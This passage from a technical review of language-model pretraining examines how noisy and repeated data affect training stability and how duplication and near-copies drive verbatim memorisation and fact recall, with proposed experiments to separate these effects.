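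The first tests used a model with 540 million parameters and 55% noise. Some runs diverged, and the risk grew as the researchers drew the random tokens from smaller sets, from the whole vocabulary of 200,000 tokens down to just five. Which five they chose made almost no difference, even though some sets contained tokens that each occurred about 12 million times in the clean text and others contained tokens that never occurred. Inserting noise caused more divergence than overwriting text with it. The effect of a small set matters for web data because real random strings draw on few symbols, such as the sixteen used in a hexadecimal hash.

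They then used the worst kind of noise, five tokens inserted at random, to compare models of different shapes.

| What varied | Layers | Parameters | Effect on divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 10 | 540 million to 3.4 billion | Small |
| Depth | 5 to 35 | 1.1 to 2.5 billion | Much more frequent in deeper models |
| Both | 5 to 20 | 480 million to 5.2 billion | More frequent in larger models |

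More noise raised the divergence rate at every model size. The most worrying result is that the 35-layer model diverged in 15% of runs at only 5% noise, because large models are at least that deep. For example, the K2 Team's 7-billion-parameter model has 36 layers, and its 32-billion-parameter model has 64. However, that is only three of 20 runs. If noise made no difference, three failures among the 40 clean and noisy runs would all be in noisy runs about 12% of the time. The result is more convincing as part of the trend across higher noise levels than alone.

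Even 5% is a lot of this kind of noise, because it scatters about 400 stray tokens through every sequence of 8,192 in otherwise good text. Hashes on real pages tend to come in unbroken runs on a small share of pages. The models also had little margin for instability, since clean runs of the 540-million-parameter model began to diverge at roughly twice the learning rate used in the noise experiments.

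Ru and colleagues saw no divergence when they trained on up to 20% random text. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the type of noise, since Ru and colleagues drew most of theirs from the full vocabulary, the mildest choice in the Meta experiments. The amount of noise and the size of the model probably matter as much as the type. Even the worst kind of noise, at 30%, caused no divergence in the 540-million-parameter model, and Ru and colleagues mostly trained a 124-million-parameter model. They also kept their noise in separate sequences, so it never interrupted good text.

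### What happens inside the model

Zhang and colleagues traced the divergences to the attention heads. A head computes a list of numbers called a query, q, for the current token and another called a key, k, for each token it can look at. It scores each pair as

z = (q · k) / √d

where d is the length of the lists, 128 in these models. The scores are known as attention logits. A function called softmax converts them into weights that add up to 1. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 200, 100 and 0 give the first token practically all the weight. A head in that state attends to a single token, and a small change in the parameters can switch it abruptly to another.

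The researchers recorded the largest attention logit in each run at step 1,000, when the earliest divergences occurred. For comparison, they also trained models on clean text with learning rates that were too high, a better-known cause of failure, and matched the two groups so that they diverged about equally often. With high learning rates, some runs diverged in every setting where the largest logit exceeded about 4,000. With noise, the threshold was about 1,800. The largest logit in noisy runs never reached 4,000, even at 70% noise, where all 20 runs diverged. The thresholds were about the same for models of 540 million, 1.5 billion and 2.8 billion parameters and for a mixture-of-experts model.

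The largest logit gives developers a way to diagnose a failed run. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise is the more likely cause if the run diverged with a largest logit between 1,800 and 4,000. But they compared only two causes, and a third might produce logits in the same range. The numbers also depend on when the logits are measured. The 2023 study that first reported a threshold for high learning rates put it at 10,000 at step 2,000.

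The logits grew because the queries and keys grew longer, not because they pointed in more similar directions. QK normalisation rescales every query and key to a standard length before multiplying them. Each query and key has 128 numbers and is rescaled to a length of √128, or 11.3, so no logit can exceed 11.3 unless the model learns an extra scaling factor. With this change, none of the 540-million-parameter runs diverged at any noise level from 30% to 70%. Zhang and colleagues did not report the same test on the deeper models, which were most at risk of diverging.

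They do not explain why noise makes queries and keys grow, or why five tokens are worse than thousands. A possible reason is that a head has to ignore the inserted tokens to predict the real ones. With only five to recognise, it can learn to ignore them almost completely, which requires large differences between logits.

Normalisation keeps training stable but does not make the noise harmless. Among the runs that did not diverge, loss on the clean tokens still rose with the noise share, so Zhang and colleagues recommend cleaning the data where possible. Some of that rise may come from the model correctly learning to expect noise, as with the random targets that Peng and Jin used. At 55% noise, this effect would add 0.8 nats to the clean-token loss.

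### Repeated text in large runs

The bad text that developers find in real runs is usually repetitive rather than random. In the Allen Institute for AI's model before OLMo 2, the loss spiked often, and the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) spiked even more often. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger models spiked more, and that these problems would eventually have made training at larger scales impossible. The batches where spikes occurred contained many long runs of repeated n-grams, meaning the same short series of tokens over and over. For example, a web table might repeat "n/a |" in forty cells in a row.

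They deleted every document in which a series of 1 to 13 tokens repeated 32 or more times in a row, and left any remaining repeated sequences out of the loss during training. In a comparison of two training runs, this eliminated many but not all of the gradient spikes. It did not affect the slow growth of the gradient norm during training, which was their other concern.

Walsh and colleagues caution that the same sequence does not always cause a spike. A sequence could cause one in a large model but not in a smaller model trained on the same data, or in one ordering of the data but not after reshuffling. Some sequences that had coincided with spikes also appeared in batches that trained normally.

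Finding such text in a spiking batch is weak evidence that it caused the spike, because batches are so large that many ordinary ones could contain it too. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on 4.2 million tokens per step, and the average page in its web data has about 1,260 tokens, so each batch held some 3,300 pages. If one page in 1,000 contained a long repeat, 96% of batches would include at least one, and if one page in 10,000 did, 28% would. Walsh and colleagues do not report how many ordinary batches contain long repeats, so their comparison of runs with and without the filter is better evidence.

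Other changes to OLMo 2 also reduced spikes, and the team measured these reductions with a spike score. The score is the percentage of training steps at which a value lies at least seven standard deviations from its average over the last 1,000 steps.

| Change | Spike score before | Spike score after |
|---|---|---|
| New starting values for the parameters | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| QK normalisation, with layer outputs normalised instead of inputs | 0.108 | 0.069 |
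| No weight decay on the token embeddings | 0.16 | 0.092 |

The scores in the first two rows are for the gradient norm, and each row has its own baseline, so the rows can't be ranked. The first test also used a short warm-up to provoke spikes. None of the three changes altered the data. The repeated-text filter has no such score, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

*Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer case. The software company JetBrains trained this 12-billion-parameter coding model on about 10.6 trillion tokens. The loss spiked twice at the very start of training because some stretches of data had almost no variety, such as a single token repeated across a whole sequence of 8,192. The team then removed every sample with fewer than 82 different tokens, or 1% of the sequence length. Mellum 2 already used QK normalisation, which prevented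 divergence in the Meta experiments but did not prevent these spikes. The report is inconsistent about the filter's effect, since elsewhere it says the filter removed periodic drops in the loss.

Kojic and colleagues also found that duplicates caused periodic dips in the loss. Their software cut long documents into pieces of 8,192 tokens, some of which were identical. It then sorted the samples by a hash of their contents, which put identical pieces next to each other. Each training phase used 16 similar shards, and a given hash value fell at about the same place in each one, so the duplicates appeared 16 times per phase. The loss dipped each time, presumably because these pieces were easy to predict. The dips were small and had no measurable effect on training, so the team left the duplicates in.

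The example developers may know best is BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. In *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, Bekman and Foreman (2024) recall that trial runs with 104 billion parameters kept diverging early on, whatever the engineers tried. They mainly blame data with a lot of garbage in it and FP16, a 16-bit number format that can't represent anything above 65,504. For the final model, the engineers used much cleaner data, normalised the token embeddings and switched to bfloat16, which also has 16 bits but keeps the range of 32-bit numbers, according to the Kempner Institute's *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*. The final run had a single loss spike, which recovered in 200 steps.

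The engineers changed all three things at once, so it's unclear how much the cleaner data contributed to the improvement. Bekman and Foreman still think spikes usually come from pockets of bad data, caused by poor shuffling or incomplete cleaning. But they write that the batch just before a spike often looks normal, and that the problem may begin many steps earlier.

### Instability without added noise

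Spikes and divergences can also arise from the way the training program updates parameters and stores numbers. Most developers use an optimiser called Adam, which adjusts the size of each parameter's updates to its recent gradients. For a parameter with gradient g, it keeps a running average of the squared gradient,

v ← β₂ × v + (1 − β₂) × g²

and divides the update by √v. Parameters with small recent gradients therefore get relatively large steps.

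Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, show how this can go wrong. When gradients become small, v shrinks and the effective step size grows, until the steps overshoot and the gradients begin to rise. Because v is a running average, it responds slowly. If a gradient suddenly becomes ten times its recent size, the divisor √v rises by only 5% with β₂ at 0.999, a common default, but more than doubles with β₂ at 0.95. The steps remain too large and the loss climbs until the gradients are big enough to raise v and restore stability.

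Bai and colleagues demonstrated this with a single parameter θ and a loss of θ²/2, which involves no data. Plain gradient descent converges on this problem at any learning rate below 2. Adam spiked at much lower rates, each time when the learning rate divided by √v reached about 38, the limit their theory predicts for the usual momentum setting. They also trained a 187-million-parameter language model on 100 billion tokens, and it spiked less often when they lowered β₂. Lowering β₂ doesn't always prevent instability, though, because the K2 Team and Zhang and colleagues both set it to 0.95 and still had unstable runs.

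Data could still contribute to instability under this account. If v has shrunk, a batch of strange text that produces a large gradient could start the overshoot. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which v for some parameters decayed almost to zero, then rose sharply when a large gradient occurred.

Number formats offer a second explanation. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, studied the output layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or output logit. Adam makes the average of these logits drift over time. In exact arithmetic this would be harmless, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. But bfloat16 keeps only about two or three significant digits. For example, a token with a logit of 3.2 is 1.6 times as likely as one with a logit of 2.7. If both logits drift up by 300, they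 become 303.2 and 302.7. In that range bfloat16 can store only even numbers, so they round to 304 and 302, and the first token becomes 7.4 times as likely as the second.

Chen and colleagues trained models of 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the standard amount for that size. All of the models used QK normalisation and trained on FineWeb with no added noise. Runs that stored the output layer entirely in bfloat16 diverged first, and runs that used bfloat16 only for that layer's calculations diverged later. Runs that did the output layer's arithmetic in 32 bits stayed stable with all five seeds. The rounding error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. Training the output layer with a simpler optimiser, or penalising large output logits, also prevented the divergences.

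Chen and colleagues also tested whether avoiding bad batches would stop ordinary spikes in models with a simpler kind of normalisation. Skipping the batch that triggered a spike and resetting the optimiser only postponed the next spike by a few steps. Excluding even the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss hid the spikes but slowed learning. Adding a learned scaling factor to the normalisation layers greatly reduced the spikes in all five pairs of runs. They acknowledge that they provoked instability with unusually high learning rates in small models, so their results may not carry over to large runs.

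A larger run suggests that they might. In 2025, the open-source project Marin was training a 32-billion-parameter model whose loss spiked often but recovered. The developers clipped gradients more tightly and skipped steps with outlying values, with little effect. Then, after a small spike that would not have counted as a divergence under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the loss did not return to its earlier level. Skipping the problematic step did not help, and switching from Adam to an optimiser called Muon only seemed to delay the shift. The developers then added QK normalisation in the middle of the run and warmed up the learning rate again. The model caught up within about 6.5 billion tokens and the spikes stopped, without the developers cleaning the data.

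### The same data in different models

The K2-Horizon runs allow a more direct comparison because the K2 Team trained two pairs of models on the same batches at every step. The team counted a spike when the loss rose above its recent median by more than five times its typical fluctuation. The table separates spikes in the run that produced the final model from those on branches the team abandoned when it went back to a checkpoint.

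| Model | Trained on the same batches as | Spikes in the final run | Spikes on abandoned branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 billion | 36 billion | 225 | 1 |
| 36 billion (4.7 billion active per token) | 3.7 billion | 30 | 3 |
| 7 billion | 32 billion | 403 | 106 |
| 32 billion | 7 billion | 100 | 5 |

If bad batches alone caused spikes, models that read the same batches should have similar spike counts, but the counts differ by factors of four and more. The models in the first pair had different architectures but the same learning rate, so the learning rate can't explain their difference. In both pairs the smaller model spiked more, the opposite of what Walsh and colleagues saw. The team's definition of a spike measures a jump relative to each run's own fluctuations, so it doesn't show which model had larger jumps in nats.

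The timing of the spikes also points to the training settings. If bad batches alone caused them, shuffling the data should spread the spikes evenly, with about 40% in the first 40% of a run. The actual share was 43% to 67% in the runs with a constant learning rate and 91% in the smallest model, whose learning rate decayed during training. The team suspects that the constant learning rate kept the other models vulnerable to spikes for longer.

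Failures while training the largest model, which has 375 billion parameters, show how data and model state can interact. Around step 199,555 the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18. The team resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500, and in five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, the loss spiked there or within four steps. When the team restarted from step 196,000 instead, training passed the same point without a spike. More spikes followed over the next thousand steps. The team resumed from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times and got past that stretch only after rolling back to step 200,000.

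The failures at nearly the same step suggest that something in those batches triggered them. But the same data did not harm a model that had reached it by a slightly different path, so the batches alone were not enough. Similarly, Chen and colleagues note that Google's PaLM team could not reproduce its spikes by replaying the same batches from different checkpoints.

### Cause, trigger or bystander

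Noise can make training unstable in models without QK normalisation. In the Meta experiments, it was the only difference between runs that always succeeded and runs that often failed, and it had already enlarged the attention logits by step 1,000. The lowest share of random text that Zhang and colleagues report causing a divergence was 5%, so it is unknown whether the much smaller share in a cleaned corpus would do the same.

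Low-variety text seems to trigger the spikes in large runs, but whether a given batch does so depends on the model's state. The duplicates in Mellum 2, by contrast, were visible in the loss curve but did not affect the training.

A replay experiment could distinguish these roles in a particular run. It would need a checkpoint from shortly before a spike, another from a stable period of the same run, and the suspect documents from the batch where the spike occurred.

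| Checkpoint | Batch | If noise is the cause | If noise is a trigger | If noise is a bystander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the spike | As in the original run | Spike | Spike | Spike |
| Before the spike | Suspect documents replaced with ordinary ones | No spike | No spike, or a later one | Spike |
| Calm stretch | Suspect documents added | Spike | No spike | No spike |

Each cell would need several repeats, since one of the six K2-Horizon attempts passed the bad step without a spike. A control that replaces ordinary documents instead of suspect ones would show whether any change to the batch is enough to avoid the spike. The K2 Team has released its data, logs and many checkpoints, so other researchers could run a version of this test. With the logs alone, they could check whether the paired models spiked at the same steps more often than expected by chance.

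Measuring how much cleaning reduces spikes over a whole run would take far more computing. The 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model spiked about 37 times per 100,000 steps. If spikes were independent, detecting a halving of that rate would take about 130,000 steps with the bad text and as many without it. At the team's batch size, that is 2.6 trillion tokens for each run. Spikes tend to cluster, so the real requirement would be higher.

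## What duplication makes a model retain word for word

A model trained on the same passage many times can learn to recite it. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* cites a 127-page exhibit from the New York Times's December 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI, which showed GPT-4 reproducing large parts of articles when prompted with their opening sentences. Verbatim memorisation worries developers because web text includes copyrighted and private material. It also matters for the dispute about noise, because the storage a model uses to recite duplicates might otherwise hold facts.

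### Prompting with a prefix

The standard test gives the model the first k tokens of a passage from the training data. The model continues with the most probable token at each step, and the passage counts as memorised if the next l tokens all match the original. A model that had memorised the bridge notice would continue the prompt "The old bridge over the river Tamsel" with "reopened to traffic on Monday".

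Real tests use longer passages, and a single wrong token fails them. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) instead gave partial credit. They prompted models with 32 tokens and counted the token edits needed to turn their next 64 tokens into the original text.

A model can also pass a memorisation test without having memorised anything, because some text is predictable. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) describes ten experiments conducted within a single training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In one of them, the model completed 74.4% of the test sequences word for word, although none had appeared verbatim in training. A correct continuation therefore doesn't prove that the model saw the passage, though the 74.4% figure applies only to the sequences in that experiment.

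Inserting passages at random solves this problem. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of DCLM-baseline. They randomly assigned each book passage, fictional biography and test question to be inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The texts inserted 0 times serve as the control. Wei and colleagues also trained models on the same corpus without any insertions.

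### How recitation grows with copies

Two studies from 2022 found different patterns in how memorization grows with duplication. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues used the prefix test and found that the share of passages a model could complete rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel had models generate text without a prompt and counted how often training passages appeared. A passage with 10 copies appeared about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one.

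The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The prefix test has a yes-or-no outcome, while the chance of writing a whole passage unprompted is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. If extra copies raise the probability of each token by 15%, the probability of a 50-token passage rises about 1,000-fold. The loss falls by only 0.14 nats per token, so a small change in loss can correspond to a large change in the probability that a model writes a given passage.

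Duan and colleagues confirmed the logarithmic growth in Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model, and found that simple text needs fewer repeats than complex text. They measured complexity by how much a standard compression program could shrink a passage. By that measure, a menu or a copyright line should be among the easiest text to memorise, and a hash among the hardest.

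The Hubble results show that memorisation depends on the number of copies relative to the size of the corpus, and on the size of the model. Models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised the same insertions less strongly than those trained on 100 billion, and the 8-billion-parameter models memorised at lower copy counts than the 1-billion-parameter ones. The number of copies needed to detect memorisation also depends on the test. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, Wikipedia passages with 4 copies had a measurably lower loss than unseen ones, but the exact-continuation test showed a difference only from 16 copies.

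Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive text in a larger corpus. That should work for a password that appears a fixed number of times, but it should work less well for ordinary web duplicates, because the number of copies grows with the corpus.

Bordt and Pawelczyk put answers to benchmark questions into the training data for a run of 210 billion tokens. Four repeats raised scores on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 repeats raised them by 19 points. Over the whole run, 144 repeats average one every 1.5 billion tokens.

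### Does the memory last?

Retention also depended on when the texts appeared in training. When Wei and colleagues inserted them only during the first quarter, the final 1-billion-parameter model had not retained them. When they inserted all the copies in the last quarter, the model retained more than when the copies were spread across the run.

Duan and colleagues seem to disagree. They followed complex passages that Pythia and the other model had seen only once, early in training, and found no overall decline in how well the models reproduced them. The models stopped reproducing some passages at one checkpoint, then reproduced them at a later one without seeing them again. Small random changes to the parameters could also bring passages back. Both results could hold if later training makes some passages fail the prefix test without erasing them. Wei and colleagues note that their tests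 give only a lower limit on what a model has memorised.

Some of the passages that Duan and colleagues treat as single exposures may have appeared more than once in the training data. One example is a blog's disclaimer telling readers to check product claims with the manufacturer, which reads like standard wording that many blogs share. Their software looked for exact matches of 30 tokens or more, and the shared part of this disclaimer is, by a rough count, slightly shorter than that, so the software could have missed other copies.

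### Copies that are not quite the same

Near-copies like this disclaimer also contribute to memorisation. In an early experiment in *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) continued training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 books containing artificial 100-token passages that they had inserted. They then used the model's loss on a passage to infer whether it had been in the training data. They scored this method by the chance that it ranked an included passage above an excluded one, so 0.5 is guessing. The score was 0.90 for ten exact copies, 0.87 for ten versions with 4 tokens changed in each, and 0.59 for a single copy.

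Their later study, *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), uses such scores to calculate ρ, the number of exact copies that each near-copy is equivalent to. If ten near-copies produce the same score as six exact copies, ρ is about 0.6. The table gives the results for a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

| Change to a 100-token passage | Worth of each near-copy (ρ) |
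|---|---|
| 1 random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 random tokens inserted after every 20 | 0.70 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.54 |
| 50 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by a Llama 3 model | 0.13 |

The study's headline figure, that a near-copy can be worth 0.8 of an exact copy, is the top of a range. With a tenth of the tokens replaced, the values ran from 0.60 to 0.65 in the models tested. In the university's announcement of the study, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, Ntumba (2026) goes further and states that even reworded text can contribute nearly as much as exact copies. The paraphrase results contradict this. Paraphrases counted for more when they shared more four-token runs with the original, so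 the overlap in wording probably explains most of their effect.

These experiments briefly continued training small models on 8.8 million tokens, and Shilov and colleagues caution that larger models trained from scratch may rely more on meaning. The work by Kazdan and colleagues on translated documents suggests the same.

### Why removing exact copies leaves much of the effect

To see how common near-copies are, Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens that had already been deduplicated at the document level. They picked 100 passages that each still occurred about 1,000 times word for word. On average, each passage had another 3,000 near-copies within 10 edits and over 20,000 within 50.

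If each of the 3,000 closest near-copies counts as 0.6 to 0.8 of an exact copy, together they equal 1,800 to 2,400 exact copies. Removing all the exact copies but one would therefore leave about two thirds of the total. This assumes that the values add up across thousands of copies as they do across ten, which nobody has tested.

Exact-substring matching with a threshold of 50 tokens also removes near-copies that share a long enough run with the passage. About 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits would still remain. Each has more than 0.3 times the effect of an exact copy, so together they equal at least 750 exact copies. If memorisation grows with the logarithm of the number of copies, cutting the effective number from about 3,000 to 750 lowers memorisation by only about 60% of what a tenfold increase would add.

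A few well-placed changes are enough to avoid a match under the 50-token rule. Suppose a 100-token passage has one changed token in each block of 25. The longest possible unchanged run is 48 tokens, between a change at the start of one block and a change at the end of the next. The passage therefore has no 50-token match, although 96% of its tokens are unchanged.

The passages in this search were among the most repeated in the corpus, so the figures don't describe typical text. But highly repeated passages are most at risk of recitation, and SlimPajama contains more than 700,000 that occur at least 1,000 times. Near-copies also make the 2022 curves harder to interpret. In the Pile, almost 30% of duplicated passages had at least one near-copy with no more than 4 of 100 tokens changed, so a model that could recite a passage with "10 copies" may have been trained on nearly the same text more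 than 10 times.

Removing near-copies can also remove rare facts. One cluster in SlimPajama consists of Wikipedia articles about French communes, which share a template and differ only in the name and a few details. The repeated wording is of little use, but each article contains facts that appear in few other places.

### Reciting a passage and using a fact

Suppose the bridge notice appears 200 times verbatim. A model may complete the notice perfectly when given its opening and still fail to answer "When did the bridge over the Tamsel reopen?", because it only ever had to predict the date after the same preceding text. If 200 writers describe the reopening in their own words, the model has to link the date to the bridge across different wordings.

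Hubble offers the best evidence for this distinction in models trained on real web text. Its invented biographies give details such as nationality, birthplace and university in prose. When prompted with a biography up to one of these details, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens supplied the detail nearly every time, even if the training data contained only 16 copies of the biography. It did much worse when prompted with only the person's name.

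Wei and colleagues then trained models on reworded biographies instead of exact copies. At high counts, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on reworded text was better at supplying details from the name alone. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments, in which models trained on constantly reworded text could use the facts to answer new questions.

Results on test questions were less encouraging. A Hubble model that had seen paraphrases of MMLU questions still couldn't answer the originals. Wei and colleagues also planted items from the pronoun test WinoGrande in multiple-choice form. When they tested the model on the same items as fill-in-the-gap sentences, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. Rewording seems to help models use simple links between a name and a detail, but these results don't show that it helps with every kind of content.

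Both lines of work support a deduplication threshold that removes near-identical copies and keeps independently worded accounts. The copies mostly strengthen recitation, while the independent accounts contribute little to it and probably do more for usable knowledge. Such a threshold would benefit both privacy and knowledge.

### Which facts a model keeps

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling*, tried to predict from a corpus which facts a model would be able to recall. They took 12,671 facts, such as the city where an organisation has its headquarters, and asked 24 models with 14 million to 176 billion parameters about each in 20 wordings. For each fact, they counted the share of training documents that mention the subject, P(s), the answer, P(o), and both together, P(s, o). They then calculated

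I = P(s, o) × log₂[P(s, o) / (P(s) × P(o))]

The first factor measures how often the two occur together. The second, which Jiang and colleagues call specificity, is large when the two occur together far more often than by chance. The researchers took the logarithm of I, rescaled it to between 0 and 1, and raised the result to the power 1 + 1/log₂Φ, where Φ is the number of parameters.

For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the frequency of the pair alone explained 60% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.60), and frequency and specificity together explained 85%. For example, Csepel SC, a sports club in Budapest, appears with the city in only 172 documents, but those are 43% of all the documents that mention the club, and the model's accuracy on its location was 66%.

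The high R² values are for averages, because Jiang and colleagues grouped facts with similar scores before fitting the line. For single facts, the typical error is about 27 percentage points with the full formula and 30 with frequency alone. The correction for model size barely changes the predictions. For a fact with a rescaled score of 0.5, it raises the prediction by only 1% between 14 million and 176 billion parameters, although measured accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size.

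Jiang and colleagues also infer an upper limit on what pre-training can make a model retain, because even the facts with the highest scores reached only 53% to 63% accuracy in the largest models of four families. Part of that limit may come from the test. For example, accuracy was 4% on "Paris is located in", where the expected answer was Europe, so a model that correctly answered "France" would be marked wrong. The limit may also differ for models much better than those they studied, most of which date from 2023 or earlier.

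The formula counts documents, so 1,000 copies of one page score the same as 1,000 pages that state the fact in different words. If the Hubble result holds generally, the fact should be easier for a model to use in the second case. Nobody has tested whether adding the number of distinct wordings to the formula improves its predictions. Jiang and colleagues suggest that removing irrelevant text could improve specificity, but they did not train a model to test this. Their suggestion would apply to a footer that puts a company's name on thousands of unrelated pages.

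### Does recitation displace facts?

The idea that memorized text displaces facts is an inference from two earlier results. Repeated text can make a model worse at predicting other text, and facts compete for storage with anything else that lowers the loss. Together, these results suggest that a model that recites more text retains fewer facts, but neither comes from counting the facts a model lost while it learned to recite.

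Results that seem to show the opposite come from runs in which little of the training data was inserted or altered. The Hubble models with insertions did as well on general benchmarks as those without, but the insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus. Even if all 79.9 million inserted tokens had been different, storing them at 4.2 bits each would have taken about 340 million bits, a third of what a model with 1 billion parameters holds at 1 bit per parameter. Most were repeats, so the real figure is far lower. Bordt and Pawelczyk altered 1.8% of the tokens in their run and found little change in overall performance, but benchmark averages can miss a loss of rare facts.

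In one Hubble experiment, Wei and colleagues trained three more models of 1 billion parameters, one given only the book passages and paraphrases, one only the personal data and one only the test questions. Each memorised its material about as well as the model that received everything, so in these amounts, combining the three kinds of text did not noticeably reduce memorisation of any one of them.

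Memorised text may also be separable from the rest of what a model learns. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes a method called memorisation sinks, which activates a unique set of neurons for each training sequence. Memorised text collects in those neurons, so developers can remove it more easily without harming general language ability. Because this result depends on a special training method, it doesn't show that ordinary models store memorised text separately from facts, or that the capacity used for memorised text would otherwise have stored facts.

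This could be measured directly by adding repeated documents to the planted-biography experiment proposed earlier for the capacity question. The experiment would use the 344-million-parameter model from the repetition experiments and its 6.9 billion training tokens. Biographies of 50,000 invented people, each shown 100 times, would take up 5% of the tokens and contain about 2.75 million bits of facts. Half of the people would have reworded biographies, and each of the others would have a single text repeated unchanged. Another 10% of the tokens would come from a pool of web documents shown 155 times each, the repetition count that was most damaging for that model.

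The control would use the same tokens but leave the pool out of the loss, so the model reads the repeated documents without having to predict them. Any difference in recall of the planted facts would then come from learning the repeated text rather than from the space it takes up in the training data. The pool takes about 19 million bits to store, seven times as many as all the planted facts, so even partial displacement should be visible.

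Varying the repeat count would test whether storage causes the loss of facts. If it does, the loss should rise and fall with the amount of text the model can recite. At 20,000 repeats the pool shrinks to about 35,000 tokens, which would take up very little of the model's capacity, so recall should recover. If recall stays low, the harm comes from something other than storage, such as the distorted fit in the regression example. In the same run, comparing the two halves of the planted population on newly worded questions would show how much of the retained material the model could use and how much it could only recite.
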